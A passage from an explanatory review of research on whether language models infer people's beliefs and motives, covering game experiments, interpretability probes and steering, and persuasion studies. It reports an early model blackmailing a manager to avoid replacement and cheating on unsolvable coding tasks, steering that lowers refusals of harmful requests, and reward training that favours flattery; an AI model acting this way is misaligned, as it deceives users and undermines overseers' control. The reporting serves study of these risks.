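Only GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 with the special prompt did about as well as people, and the rest earned significantly less. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) had earlier reported something similar with GPT-4, which took turns with the other player from the sixth round when it had to consider the other player's move before choosing its own.

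The prompt may have helped GPT-4.1 by improving its predictions of the employer's moves, which were better than chance. DeepSeek and Gemini also earned much more than before, even though DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were significantly worse. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking earned more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive.

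The second game was rock-paper-scissors against opponents of three levels of sophistication. GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit each opponent and outperformed people. Its reasoning was well above the most basic order that Wang and colleagues reported two years earlier, although the tests were different. Sohail and colleagues inferred this depth by fitting models of different strategies to its sequence of choices. A good fit means that GPT-5 chose as a player with second-order beliefs would, but some other process inside it could produce the same choices.

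### Can a model recognise greed?

Everyone knows that the opponents in these games want to win. *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* (Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several recent models can recognise motives that differ from player to player, such as greed and risk aversion. It used two games that psychologists had already tried on people.

Van Baar et al. (2021) used the Social Prediction Game in experiments with 501 people. Participants watch a player make a series of choices and predict each one. *Adolescents infer latent motives to build generalizable models of others' behavior*, which used a version for teenagers, describes the choice as sharing coins with another player or keeping them. If both share, each gets 10 coins. In the original game, each gets 5 if both keep.

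The other two amounts change from round to round. Call S what the player gets for sharing with somebody who keeps, and T what the player gets for keeping while the other shares. A greedy player goes for the largest amount on offer, and therefore keeps whenever T is above 10. A risk-averse player avoids the smallest amount, and therefore keeps whenever S is below 5. This gives four kinds of game:

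| Game | T | S | Greedy player | Risk-averse player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | below 10 | above 5 | shares | shares |
| Snowdrift | above 10 | above 5 | keeps | shares |
| Stag Hunt | below 10 | below 5 | shares | keeps |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | above 10 | below 5 | keeps | keeps |

An observer can tell the two kinds of player apart only by watching them play Snowdrift or Stag Hunt. Both kinds share half the time overall, so counting how often a player shares doesn't distinguish them, and they act alike in Harmony and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The observer in Cao and colleagues' proof similarly needed sufficiently different environments.

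People do learn the motive and use it in new games, but they also start with ideas about which motives are likely. In an experiment with 150 people, participants correctly predicted the greedy and risk-averse players 72% of the time on average. For players who followed the reverse of these rules, the figure was only 47%, though the reversed rules are no more complicated. A pure pattern detector would have predicted all four players equally well. These starting ideas seem to be among the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann think observers must bring.

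Shrestha and colleagues found that the best models came close to human accuracy when the players had human motives. But the models' predictions did not improve over the rounds, because the models failed to detect the statistical pattern in a player's choices.

It may seem odd that a model can nearly match people without learning anything about the player, but the table shows how it could happen. Suppose a predictor always says "share" in Harmony and "keep" in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and tosses a coin in the other two games. If half the rounds are of each sort, it will be right in

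0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%

of them, slightly more often than the people were. The calculation uses the original players and mix of games, and the models may have done something else. But it shows that in this game, accuracy near the human level is compatible with having no idea whether the player is greedy. The human average also hides a large difference. People were right about the greedy player 87% of the time and about the risk-averse one only 56% of the time, apparently because few of them considered risk aversion at all.

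The harder part of the test is applying the motive to a different game. After watching a player in the Social Prediction Game, the participant becomes an employer in the inspection game, with the same player as the employee. A greedy employee will shirk, because shirking pays best if nobody checks, while a risk-averse one will work to avoid losing the wage. People drew this conclusion and were willing to pay about $20 to inspect the greedy player and about $15 to inspect the risk-averse one. The models could not recognise the player's motive or apply what they had seen to the new game.

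This experiment is the most direct test here of whether models can infer a motive. The models seem to know what people in general are likely to do with a given set of payoffs, but they did not learn what this particular person wanted. An assistant with this limitation would handle questions about locked doors well, since most people who ask are tenants, but it would keep treating a burglar as a tenant even after several suspicious messages.

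Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the models may lack reasoning capabilities, but that seems too broad a conclusion to draw from these results. A model might be able to reason about greed when somebody raises the subject but not think of it unprompted. This is plausible because a "predict first" instruction produced large gains in experiments by Sohail and colleagues. One way to test it would be to ask a model to name the player's motive before each prediction.

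### One theory or many habits?

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, argue that a theory of mind is a theory because the same understanding applies across settings. They describe it as a causal model of how beliefs, desires and costs produce actions. It should support both predicting actions from mental states and inferring mental states from actions. They don't require it to resemble the human one.

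In the first task, a character called Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason's beliefs about the contents may be wrong, and he likes at least one of the fruits. The researchers asked GPT-4o to predict which container he would open, using all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and contents. The sensible answer is the box, unless he believes it holds only fruit he dislikes. GPT-4o's predictions agreed better with a set of rules that uses beliefs, desires and effort, as people do, than with simpler rules that leave out one of the three.

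The researchers then moved the problems to a foreign film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or both, and the character has beliefs and tastes as before. The film that starts soon corresponds to the box and the later film to the basket, so every fruit problem has an exact counterpart. GPT-4o's answers still matched the full set of rules best, but less closely than before. Its confidence in each action for a fruit problem poorly predicted its confidence for the matching film problem, with a correlation of 0.48.

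When the researchers asked GPT-4o to infer the mental state from the action, the correlation between the two settings was 0.78 for beliefs and 0.18 for desires. GPT-4o seemed to have something like a general way to infer beliefs, but not desires.

Their last test compared a model's answers within one setting. A model that infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he likes apples should also predict, when given that desire, that he walks to the basket. A model with an odd theory of Jason would still pass if it used the same theory in both directions. The researchers also applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's action predictions, as in inverse planning, and compared the result with the mental states the model had inferred directly. GPT-4o fell short on both measures in both settings.

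The same model matched people on the hardest Strange Stories. The two findings are compatible, because explaining a white lie doesn't require a single theory that also covers fruit and films. But the demand for near-perfect consistency is open to criticism. The settings match only if waiting 85 minutes for a film is about as much trouble as walking 50 steps, or if the difference doesn't matter, and people might reasonably disagree about that. The study uses a set of rules as its standard for human judgement, so it remains unclear how consistent actual people would be between the two settings.

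The researchers ran the tests in November 2024 on the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They expected other models to fail too but tested only this one. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) provides indirect evidence about a later model, GPT-5.4. In its repeated game of hide-and-seek, the seeker wins by making the same choice as the opponent, and the hider wins by making a different one. The opponents are programs, some of which form beliefs about what the other player will do next. The experimenters can look up these beliefs for any round, which they could not do with a human player.

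When GPT-5.4 received an opponent's rules for updating its beliefs, it worked out the opponent's next move almost exactly in 96% of cases. When it received the opponent's actual beliefs, it chose the best move in 96% of rounds, up from 67%. But when it had only the history of play, its reports of what the opponent believed had a mean squared error of 0.027, worse than the 0.013 it would have had by always answering "fifty-fifty". Asking GPT-5.4 to state the opponent's belief before forecasting the move did not reliably improve the forecast.

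Each of these tests had only 6 to 24 matches, but the results fit the pattern seen with GPT-4o and in the experiment on greed. Models can often predict what somebody with given beliefs and desires will do, but they have more trouble inferring beliefs and desires from what somebody has done. This suggests that the weakness persists in models newer than GPT-4o, though these tests don't show whether GPT-5.4 would also fail on fruit and films.

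A result from Xie and colleagues suggests that a model can win more often without forming a better picture of what its opponent thinks. This could reconcile GPT-5's success at rock-paper-scissors with the findings it may seem to contradict. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model than GPT-5, on records of hide-and-seek, which raised its score as seeker against a sophisticated opponent from −13.5 to +2.3 per match. Similar training that also covered its stated strategy improved its play too, but its reports of the opponent's beliefs remained less accurate than a guess of "fifty-fifty".

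### A model trained to predict participants

The models discussed so far learned about people from general text. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues describe Centaur, a language model they trained on people's choices in psychology experiments to predict what participants choose. Researchers disagree about whether Centaur captures human cognition, because a model that predicts people's choices may not explain them.

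Such a model may help psychologists find explanations. If it predicts choices better than a psychologist's theory does, then the theory has missed some regularity, and the psychologist can look for it in the cases where the two disagree. But the regularity itself would still need explaining. The strategies that Sohail and colleagues fitted to their games have parts with a psychological meaning, such as how strongly a player responds to an opponent's past moves, whereas Centaur's weights have no such labels. Centaur may accurately predict that a participant will choose the risky gamble, but its workings would need explaining before they could help a psychologist understand why.

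Even if Centaur's predictions were always correct, they would not establish what the participants wanted, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would apply to them too.

### What a pass and a failure show

A pass is stronger evidence that a model infers beliefs when the test rules out other ways of getting the right answers. Trott and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot check what commercial models' training data contained, which makes memorisation hard to rule out. Newly written stories prevent a model from reciting an answer, but the form of a false-belief story is so well known that a model might still recognise it with new names and a different container. Versions in which one changed fact reverses the answer, like the plastic box, guard against this better.

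A company that wants to know which customers will cancel a subscription needs only good predictions, and a system might persuade somebody without a unified theory of minds. But Muchovej and colleagues argue that a model with a real theory of mind would deserve more trust in situations unlike its training data, and a score on familiar stories cannot show that a model deserves that trust.

Failures are hard to interpret because models are sensitive to the prompt. With only the ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 played the inspection game much worse than people, but one added instruction closed the gap. An instruction that helps one model also may not help another. Xie and colleagues tried a format in which the model describes the opponent's strategy and predicts its move before choosing its own. This raised GPT-5.4's score as hider by 9 points per match against one opponent. Against a simpler opponent,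 which repeats winning moves and changes losing ones, a similar format lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score by 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider.

A failure under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, but failures are more informative when they follow a consistent pattern. If a model handles beliefs well when it is told them but not when it has to infer them, it is probably not confused about the task in general, because that confusion should affect both cases. Even then, researchers can't tell from the answers alone whether the model never inferred the belief or inferred it and failed to use it, so they also look for representations of belief in the model's activations.

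## Do models hold an internal picture of the people they talk to?

Researchers first searched models' activations for the beliefs of story characters, because a story specifies what each character has seen. Users are harder to study because they rarely describe themselves and the model may represent them incorrectly.

An internal picture of a person could contain several kinds of information. Someone who asks how to open a locked door might be a student (an attribute), think their flatmate is away (a belief), be close to panic (an emotion) and want to get indoors (a motive). Evidence that a model represents one of these is not evidence that it represents the others. For example, a model could represent that the person is a student close to panic without representing whether they want to get into their own home or burgle someone else's.

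### A character's belief and the facts

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for representations of a character's beliefs inside Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. After each story, the researchers added a statement, such as that the pitcher contains oat milk. They trained one set of probes to predict from the model's activations whether the statement was true, and another to predict whether Noor believed it.

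The researchers trained a separate probe on each attention head, a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Most heads were useless for predicting Noor's belief, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers predicted it with over 80% accuracy.

The researchers then steered the most informative heads in the direction representing "Noor believes this, and it is false". Accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while steering in random directions made no difference. Accuracy on questions about true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. The share of stories in which the model got both versions right, which is the better measure, rose from 31% to 58%.

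In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the same steering raised false-belief accuracy from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories where the model got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. The steering seems to have shifted the model toward one answer more than it improved how well the model tracked what the character saw. The Mistral result is therefore decent causal evidence that a representation of belief affects the answers, and the DeepSeek result is much weaker evidence. Neither result explains how a model gets from "Noor does not see" to "Noor believes it is oat milk".

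### Looking things up in the story

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced more of the steps, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 80 layers. Their stories all have the same form. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains, and it appears to do so as follows:

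1. It marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all "second".
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup alongside the mark for the drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their marks to the last token of the prompt. Attention finds the place in the story with matching marks and brings back the drink's mark, "second drink".
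4. It uses that mark to find the second drink in the story and brings back the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call steps of this kind lookbacks. A lookback works like a cloakroom ticket, with one copy of the number on the coat and another in the owner's pocket. The model processes the story before it receives the question, so it is useful to label things so that they are easy to find later.

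The best evidence for this account comes from swapping activations between two stories. The researchers ran the model on a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, and copied the activations at the last token into the run on the original story. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", so the activations already contained the word itself by that point. When the researchers copied them between layers 34 and 52, the answer became "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Beer is the first drink in the original story, so this is what we would expect if the activations in those layers contain only "first drink".

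If the text adds that Carla can observe Bob, the model also forms a mark for that sentence and uses it at later tokens to look up something about Bob. When the researchers copied activations from a story where one character could see the other into one where that character couldn't, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. They suspect that the model retrieves Bob's "first" mark, but say that stories with only two characters cannot settle this.

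Each experiment used 80 examples that the model already answered correctly, so the account covers successes on very simple stories. Much of the mechanism would also help answer who poured what, which requires no theory of mind. The lookup that depends on who can see whom is more specific to beliefs. The stories mostly contrast knowing with not knowing, whereas in a false-belief task the model must keep two conflicting answers apart.

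### Blue for Anna, red in reality

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied that conflict directly in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. They told models that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red, and asked for either her belief or the real colour.

The researchers searched for a small set of directions in the activations that controls the answer. They copied only the part of the activations along these directions from one run to another. If the answer changes from "blue" to the other run's colour, that part, which they call the value slot, holds the colour.

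The slot seems to work as plain "blue" rather than something like "blue, according to Anna". Directions that the researchers found using questions about belief also controlled the answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of their usual effect.

The model chooses between Anna's colour and the real one elsewhere, at the last token of the question. The researchers took activations from a text about somebody's belief about another object, with a third colour, such as green. They copied a small part of these activations into that token, in a question the model would normally answer with "red". In every test case, the answer changed to "blue", Anna's colour. It would have changed to "green" if the copied part had carried a colour. A different part, taken from a text about reality, switched the answer from Anna's colour to the real one. The researchers call these parts routers because they select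 which colour the model retrieves.

They also deleted the routers during ordinary runs, without copying anything in. In OLMo-2-7B, deleting the belief router reduced accuracy on questions about belief from 96% to zero, while deleting random directions had almost no effect. This matters because an artificial swap can sometimes change an answer through a path the model doesn't normally use.

Anna's belief can enter the slot because the text states it or because the model infers it from what she saw. Changing which of two events a character witnessed changed the inferred belief in about 99% of cases, but when the text stated the belief, a sentence about what the character saw rarely changed it. Still, directions found for either kind of belief also controlled much of the other. In the story of the cellar key, a model might hold "box" and "basket" in the same format, and a question about the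 tenant's belief would select "box". The experiments don't cover the next step, predicting where the tenant will look.

They also include an example of the difference between information being present in a model and the model using it. In one model, a probe on the activations at the colour word could tell with 100% accuracy whether the text had presented the colour as a belief or as a fact. But the swaps show that the directions controlling the colour there don't distinguish belief from reality.

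Steele and colleagues ran the interventions on three families of models, with 7 or 14 billion weights, using a few sentence patterns and a small set of colours. One of their secondary checks failed on the Qwen models. The result is good causal evidence about how these models answer simple questions about belief, but people rarely state beliefs outright in conversation.

### A dashboard for the user model

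Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used probes to look for information about the user inside a chat model. They had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users of a given age, gender, education or social class, and used these to train probes on Llama 2 Chat 13B. The probes classified the user's attribute correctly in 94% to 98% of held-out conversations.

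To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers steered it while it answered 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 then tried to match each pair of answers to the two types of user the model had been steered towards. It succeeded for 93% to 100% of the questions. In one example, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When steered towards a user of low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights.

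The dashboard showed the four probe readings beside the chat and let users change them. In a study with 19 people, most of them students or researchers, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns. Averaged over all turns, they were right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%).

One man noticed that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, and the dashboard showed that it had classified him as a woman. The probe had apparently read the model's classification correctly, but a comparison with users' real attributes counts that reading as an error.

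### Measuring what the model assumes

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a study by the research organisation Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure what they call a revealed belief, meaning what the model assumes about the user in its later answers. If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan.

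To measure a revealed belief, the researchers add a follow-up request to a conversation, have the model answer it several times, ask another language model what each answer implies about the user, and average the results. For gender, they asked for an imaginary Wikipedia summary of the user's life and an imaginary obituary, and kept only conversations in which both implied the same gender. Other requests were useless for this. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, nearly always made the main character female when asked for a story about the user, whatever the conversation.

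They also trained a decoder, a second copy of the model that receives the first copy's activations and answers questions about them in words. To make the training data, they gave the model hidden instructions containing a fact about the user, such as that the user exercises a few times a month, and then a question from the user. They kept the cases where the model's answer reflected the fact. The decoder received activations only from the user's question, so it couldn't read the instructions directly. They trained it on 74 kinds of attributes and held back six more, including gender, to test whether it could handle new ones.

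The hardest test used PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations whose participants had described themselves in a survey. The results for gender with Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Method | Compared with | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | the user's stated gender | 56% |
| Decoder | the user's stated gender | 61% |
| Decoder | the model's revealed belief | 73% |

The 61% depends on how well the model guesses gender as well as on how well the decoder reads the guess, and it is modest for a question with two common answers. The 73% is a better measure of the decoder. At 73%, the decoder also beats a probe that the researchers trained on users' stated gender, which suggests the decoder picked up some of the model's mistakes. But the figure covers one attribute in one small model, and only conversations in which the model's assumptions were consistent. For the larger 70B model and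 for other attributes in PRISM, the researchers couldn't find follow-up requests free of strong bias.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether the information affects behaviour. They adjusted the model's activations until the decoder gave a different answer about the user, then let the model continue from the adjusted activations. This changed the model's behaviour for most attributes they tried when the decoder read every layer. A decoder that read only a middle layer was about as accurate but worked poorly for changing behaviour. In another test, they identified 14 neurons that pushed the model towards assuming a user was French. Strengthening these neurons changed the model's assumption, and the decoder's answers changed to match, although its training had included no such interventions.

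### Rewriting a belief about the user

Holmov and colleagues developed Belief Self-Distillation, a method that jointly trains ways to read and rewrite a model's internal picture of its user. They chose 13 user attributes, including gender, income, trust in AI, emotional state and whether the user's intent is benign or adversarial. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user in each of about 58,000 real conversations and adversarial prompts. They treated its answers as its beliefs, whether or not the answers were correct.

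The method then uses two copies of the model, neither of which changes during training. One copy, the teacher, processes the conversation. The other, the student, sees only a question about the user, such as which option best describes the user's intent. The training program learns two tables of numbers, A and B, that carry information from the teacher to the student:

v = A h_teacher

h′_student = h_student + B v

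For Llama-3.1-8B, A compresses an activation vector of 4,096 numbers into a user vector v of 128 numbers, and B writes v into the student's activations. The program adjusts A and B until the student's answers resemble those of the model that saw the conversation. The student receives no other information about the user, so whatever it gets right about them must have come through v.

The researchers read a belief by applying a probe to v. To change one, they calculate the difference between the average v for users the model takes to be adversarial and the average for users it takes to be benign, then steer the model by using B to write that difference into the activations. This changed 78% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about the attribute in question, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for random directions. The method was not very precise, because it also changed 37% of the answers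 about other attributes. Its advantage was smaller in the two other models they tested.

They also found that probes trained on artificial cues, such as the openly stated fact "I don't have much money", scored about 0.99 out of 1 on similar statements but only about 0.4 on natural conversations, where guessing would score 0.34. Earlier probes may therefore have been less informative about ordinary users than their accuracy suggested.

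The refusal experiment used only Llama-3.1-8B and a standard set of harmful requests. Without steering, the model refused 98% of them. When the researchers shifted the inferred intent from adversarial to benign without changing the request, the model refused 62%. Steering along random directions of the same size lowered refusals to 87%, as did changing the inferred gender from female to male. So 11 points of the 36-point drop could come from any disturbance to the activations, and about 25 seem specific to the intent direction.

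It is less clear that this direction represents intent. It almost coincides with the directions for trusting AI, tolerating its errors and having a friendly manner, so it may be closer to a general impression of how troublesome the user is. Users the model takes to be adversarial also presumably ask for worse things, so the difference between the two averages may include how harmful the request seems. Adding the direction could then make the model treat the same words as less harmful, without changing what it infers about the person. Researchers could check this by asking the model to rate the request's harmfulness with and without the direction added.

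In the locked-door example, shifting the burglar's user vector towards "benign" would probably make the model more willing to explain how to open the door. The opposite shift might make the model refuse the tenant, but Holmov and colleagues didn't test refusals in that direction. They also used requests that the model almost always refuses, and the inferred intent could well matter more for a question as ambiguous as the one about the lock.

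### Whose emotions?

A tenant who is frightened because there is a child inside needs a different answer from one who is only annoyed. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes representations of emotions in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions, then fed the stories back in and extracted a typical pattern of activations, called an emotion vector, for each emotion.

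The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol. As the researchers raised the dose to more dangerous levels and changed nothing else, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. When a user wrote that everything was terrible, the "loving" vector became active before and during the model's sympathetic reply.

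These examples mostly show the emotion that would suit the assistant's answer, which may differ from what the user feels. The user who took the Tylenol may be relaxed. The vectors can also represent other characters' emotions. In a test where the model plays an assistant handling a company's email, the "desperate" vector became active while the model processed a manager's pleading messages, and again while it composed its own response to being replaced. Anthropic concludes that the vectors mainly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, rather than a lasting record of anyone's mood.

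Steering shows that the vectors affect behaviour. An early version of the model blackmailed the manager in 22% of runs of such scenarios. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and strengthening the "calm" vector lowered it. The two vectors had the same effects on how often the model cheated on programming tasks it could not solve honestly, and it sometimes cheated with no sign of desperation in its reasoning text. Steering with positive emotion vectors also made the model more likely to choose a task. Anthropic points out that none of this shows that the model feels anything.

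These experiments changed the assistant's behaviour, but they don't show that changing a represented emotion alters which emotion the model attributes to the user. The study by Holmov and colleagues comes closer because the user's emotional state was among the attributes it rewrote, though it measured the effect on multiple-choice answers about the user.

### Motives

The evidence is weakest for motives. In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) looked for the beliefs, desires and intentions of people in negotiations and attempts at persuasion. In the negotiations, two people divide food, water and firewood, and each wants some of these more than others. The researchers passed activations from one copy of a small model to another, as Transluce did, and asked the second copy what each speaker wanted.

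In the negotiations, the second copy correctly named the speakers' desires in at most 41% of cases and their intentions in at most 21%. It did much better on some questions about persuasion, correctly naming the intentions of the person being persuaded in at least 88% of cases. The best results usually came from the earliest layers, and Li and colleagues conclude that models mainly encode mental states there.

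A simpler explanation is that the second copy worked out the motives itself. Activations in the earliest layers are still close to the words of the dialogue, so it may have received something like the text. In that case, its answers would be weak evidence of what the first copy had inferred. Li and colleagues also trained the early layers to produce activations from which the second copy could answer correctly, and report that this improved the dialogue. This suggests information about motives is useful to a model that has it, but not that ordinary models already represent motives and act on them.

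Holmov and colleagues' label "adversarial" isn't quite a motive either. It marks the user as a risk without specifying what the user is trying to achieve, so a burglar and a bored teenager testing the chatbot could receive the same label. Another of their attributes, whether the user is looking for the truth, confirmation or ways to persuade someone, is closer to a motive. But they tested refusals only with the intent direction.

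A more direct test would replace "wants to get into their own flat" with "wants to steal" in the activations, then check whether the model predicts that the person will leave when the landlord is on the way. None of these studies included such a test.

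## What do systems do with what they know about people?

An assistant can use what it knows about the tenant at the locked door to help them or to sell them something. Selling is easier to study, because researchers can ask people what they think before and after a conversation.

### Outtalking the debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three of four experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy. They then chatted with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had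 instructions to persuade by providing information.

The table gives each human group's effect compared with the neutral chat, and how much larger the AI's effect was, both in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
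| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the ten positions themselves, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win £1,000. During the coaching, they could chat with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. When the researchers compared each group only with the AI in its own experiment, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after. But the debaters themselves improved by only about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

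In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders still had a detectable effect on donations. The experiments put strangers together in a text chat where nobody could paste prepared answers, so they don't show how an AI would compare with a trusted friend or a canvasser at the door.

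The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters needed 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for only 75%. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

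A persuader can make many claims without knowing anything about the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making more claims may simply raise the chance that listeners hear the argument they are most open to. A salesman who lists many reasons to buy a new lock will probably mention burglars, and a tenant who fears burglars may feel understood.

Knowing about the listener might still make a system more persuasive, but the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts a study in which messages fitted to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive with another in which personalisation had only small effects. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gave GPT-4 demographic information about its opponents in short debates. When GPT-4 and a human debater were not equally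 persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. That figure compares GPT-4 with humans, so it doesn't show by itself how much the information helped. Demographic facts such as age and education are also only weak evidence of what someone wants.

### When saying everything fails

Researchers can test whether a persuader uses the listener's beliefs and wants only if the listener cannot be persuaded in any other way. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) built such a listener for *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*.

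In their game, the persuader wants the target to choose a particular one of three policies, and knows nine facts about what the policies would do. The target knows only some of these facts and has its own values. Suppose the persuader wants policy A, and the target likes safety, public trust and fast AI development, but currently prefers policy C. If the persuader reveals that A speeds up development and C reduces safety, the target switches to A. If the persuader also reveals that B would increase both speed and public trust, the target chooses B instead.

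The target in the first experiment was a simple program. It answered truthfully when asked what it knew or valued, volunteered nothing, and responded only to facts. In every game, two of the nine facts were needed to win, two would spoil the result and five made no difference. A persuader who states n facts at random, with repeats allowed, wins with probability

P(n) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

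The first factor is the chance of avoiding both spoiling facts. The bracketed term is the chance that both necessary facts come up, given that the spoiling ones don't. P(n) peaks at only 7.5%, with six facts, so flooding the target with information doesn't work. The persuader has to ask questions, infer which facts matter and leave out the others.

The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in only half the conditions. The researchers compared people as persuaders with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Later experiments replaced the program that played the target with people, who first played a role with assigned values and, in the third experiment, used their own. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's policy.

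| Target | o3, values hidden | People, values hidden | o3, values shown | People, values shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When the program's values were hidden, o3 did no better than chance. It revealed more facts per game than people did (5.3 compared with 2.5) and asked fewer questions. With human role-players it asked even fewer, 0.4 per game, yet it persuaded half of them. Moore and colleagues calculated that the program, given the same messages, would have chosen o3's policy in 2% of the games. Part of this difference arises because human targets sometimes went along with the persuader when two policies looked equally good, while the program always kept its first choice. Some also seem to have changed their minds about what mattered, which the program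 could not do.

The experiments with human targets were small. The researchers discarded more than half of the games, mostly because the target's first choice didn't fit the target's values. The 94% comes from 18 games. When the target's values were hidden, o3's lead over human persuaders could be due to chance. But o3 clearly persuaded people more often than random disclosure would have persuaded the program.

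If a system can persuade people with many facts and few questions, it should succeed whether or not it has a model of their motives, so its success is weak evidence that it has one. The same is true of human persuaders. When values were hidden, the messages people sent to role-players would also have won over the program in only 2% of games, though people playing against the program itself had shown that they could do better when they had to.

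The 6% doesn't prove that o3 cannot model motives either. Moore and colleagues say it may have had trouble planning over several turns, or dealing with a partner less forthcoming than the people in its training data. o3 did use the program's values well when it could see them. Similarly, in tests of hide-and-seek, GPT-5.4 chose good moves when it was told its opponent's beliefs but had difficulty inferring them.

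A newer model has done better at planning what others will believe. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked models to make characters in a simulated building hold certain beliefs. The models couldn't persuade the characters by talking, so they had to control what the characters saw by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. To make Sally believe that a marble is still in the basket, for example, a model has to send her out before it moves the marble. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, though its performance varied more from one setting to another.

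So o3's results don't show that language models are completely unable to plan around other minds. However, Slater and colleagues told the models in their experiment which beliefs to create, and the characters did not act on their own. No model had to find out what a character wanted. Both models and people were worse at creating false beliefs than true ones, because creating a false belief required hiding something.

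### Telling people what they want to hear

A system can also influence people even when nobody asks it to. Suppose the tenant kicked the door in because their flatmate didn't answer the phone, and then asks a chat assistant whether that was reasonable. The assistant might reply that anyone would have done the same, or that the tenant should apologise to the flatmate and replace the door.

When developers train a model on human ratings, they often first fit a second network, the reward model, which gives each reply a score r. They choose the scores so that they match the raters' choices:

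P(rater prefers reply A to reply B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If raters pick the flattering reply 60% of the time, its score has to be ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the other reply's. Training then makes the chat model more likely to write replies with high scores. Anything raters tend to like, including agreement with the user, raises a reply's score, even if nobody wants flattery. Most raters may believe they are rewarding helpfulness.

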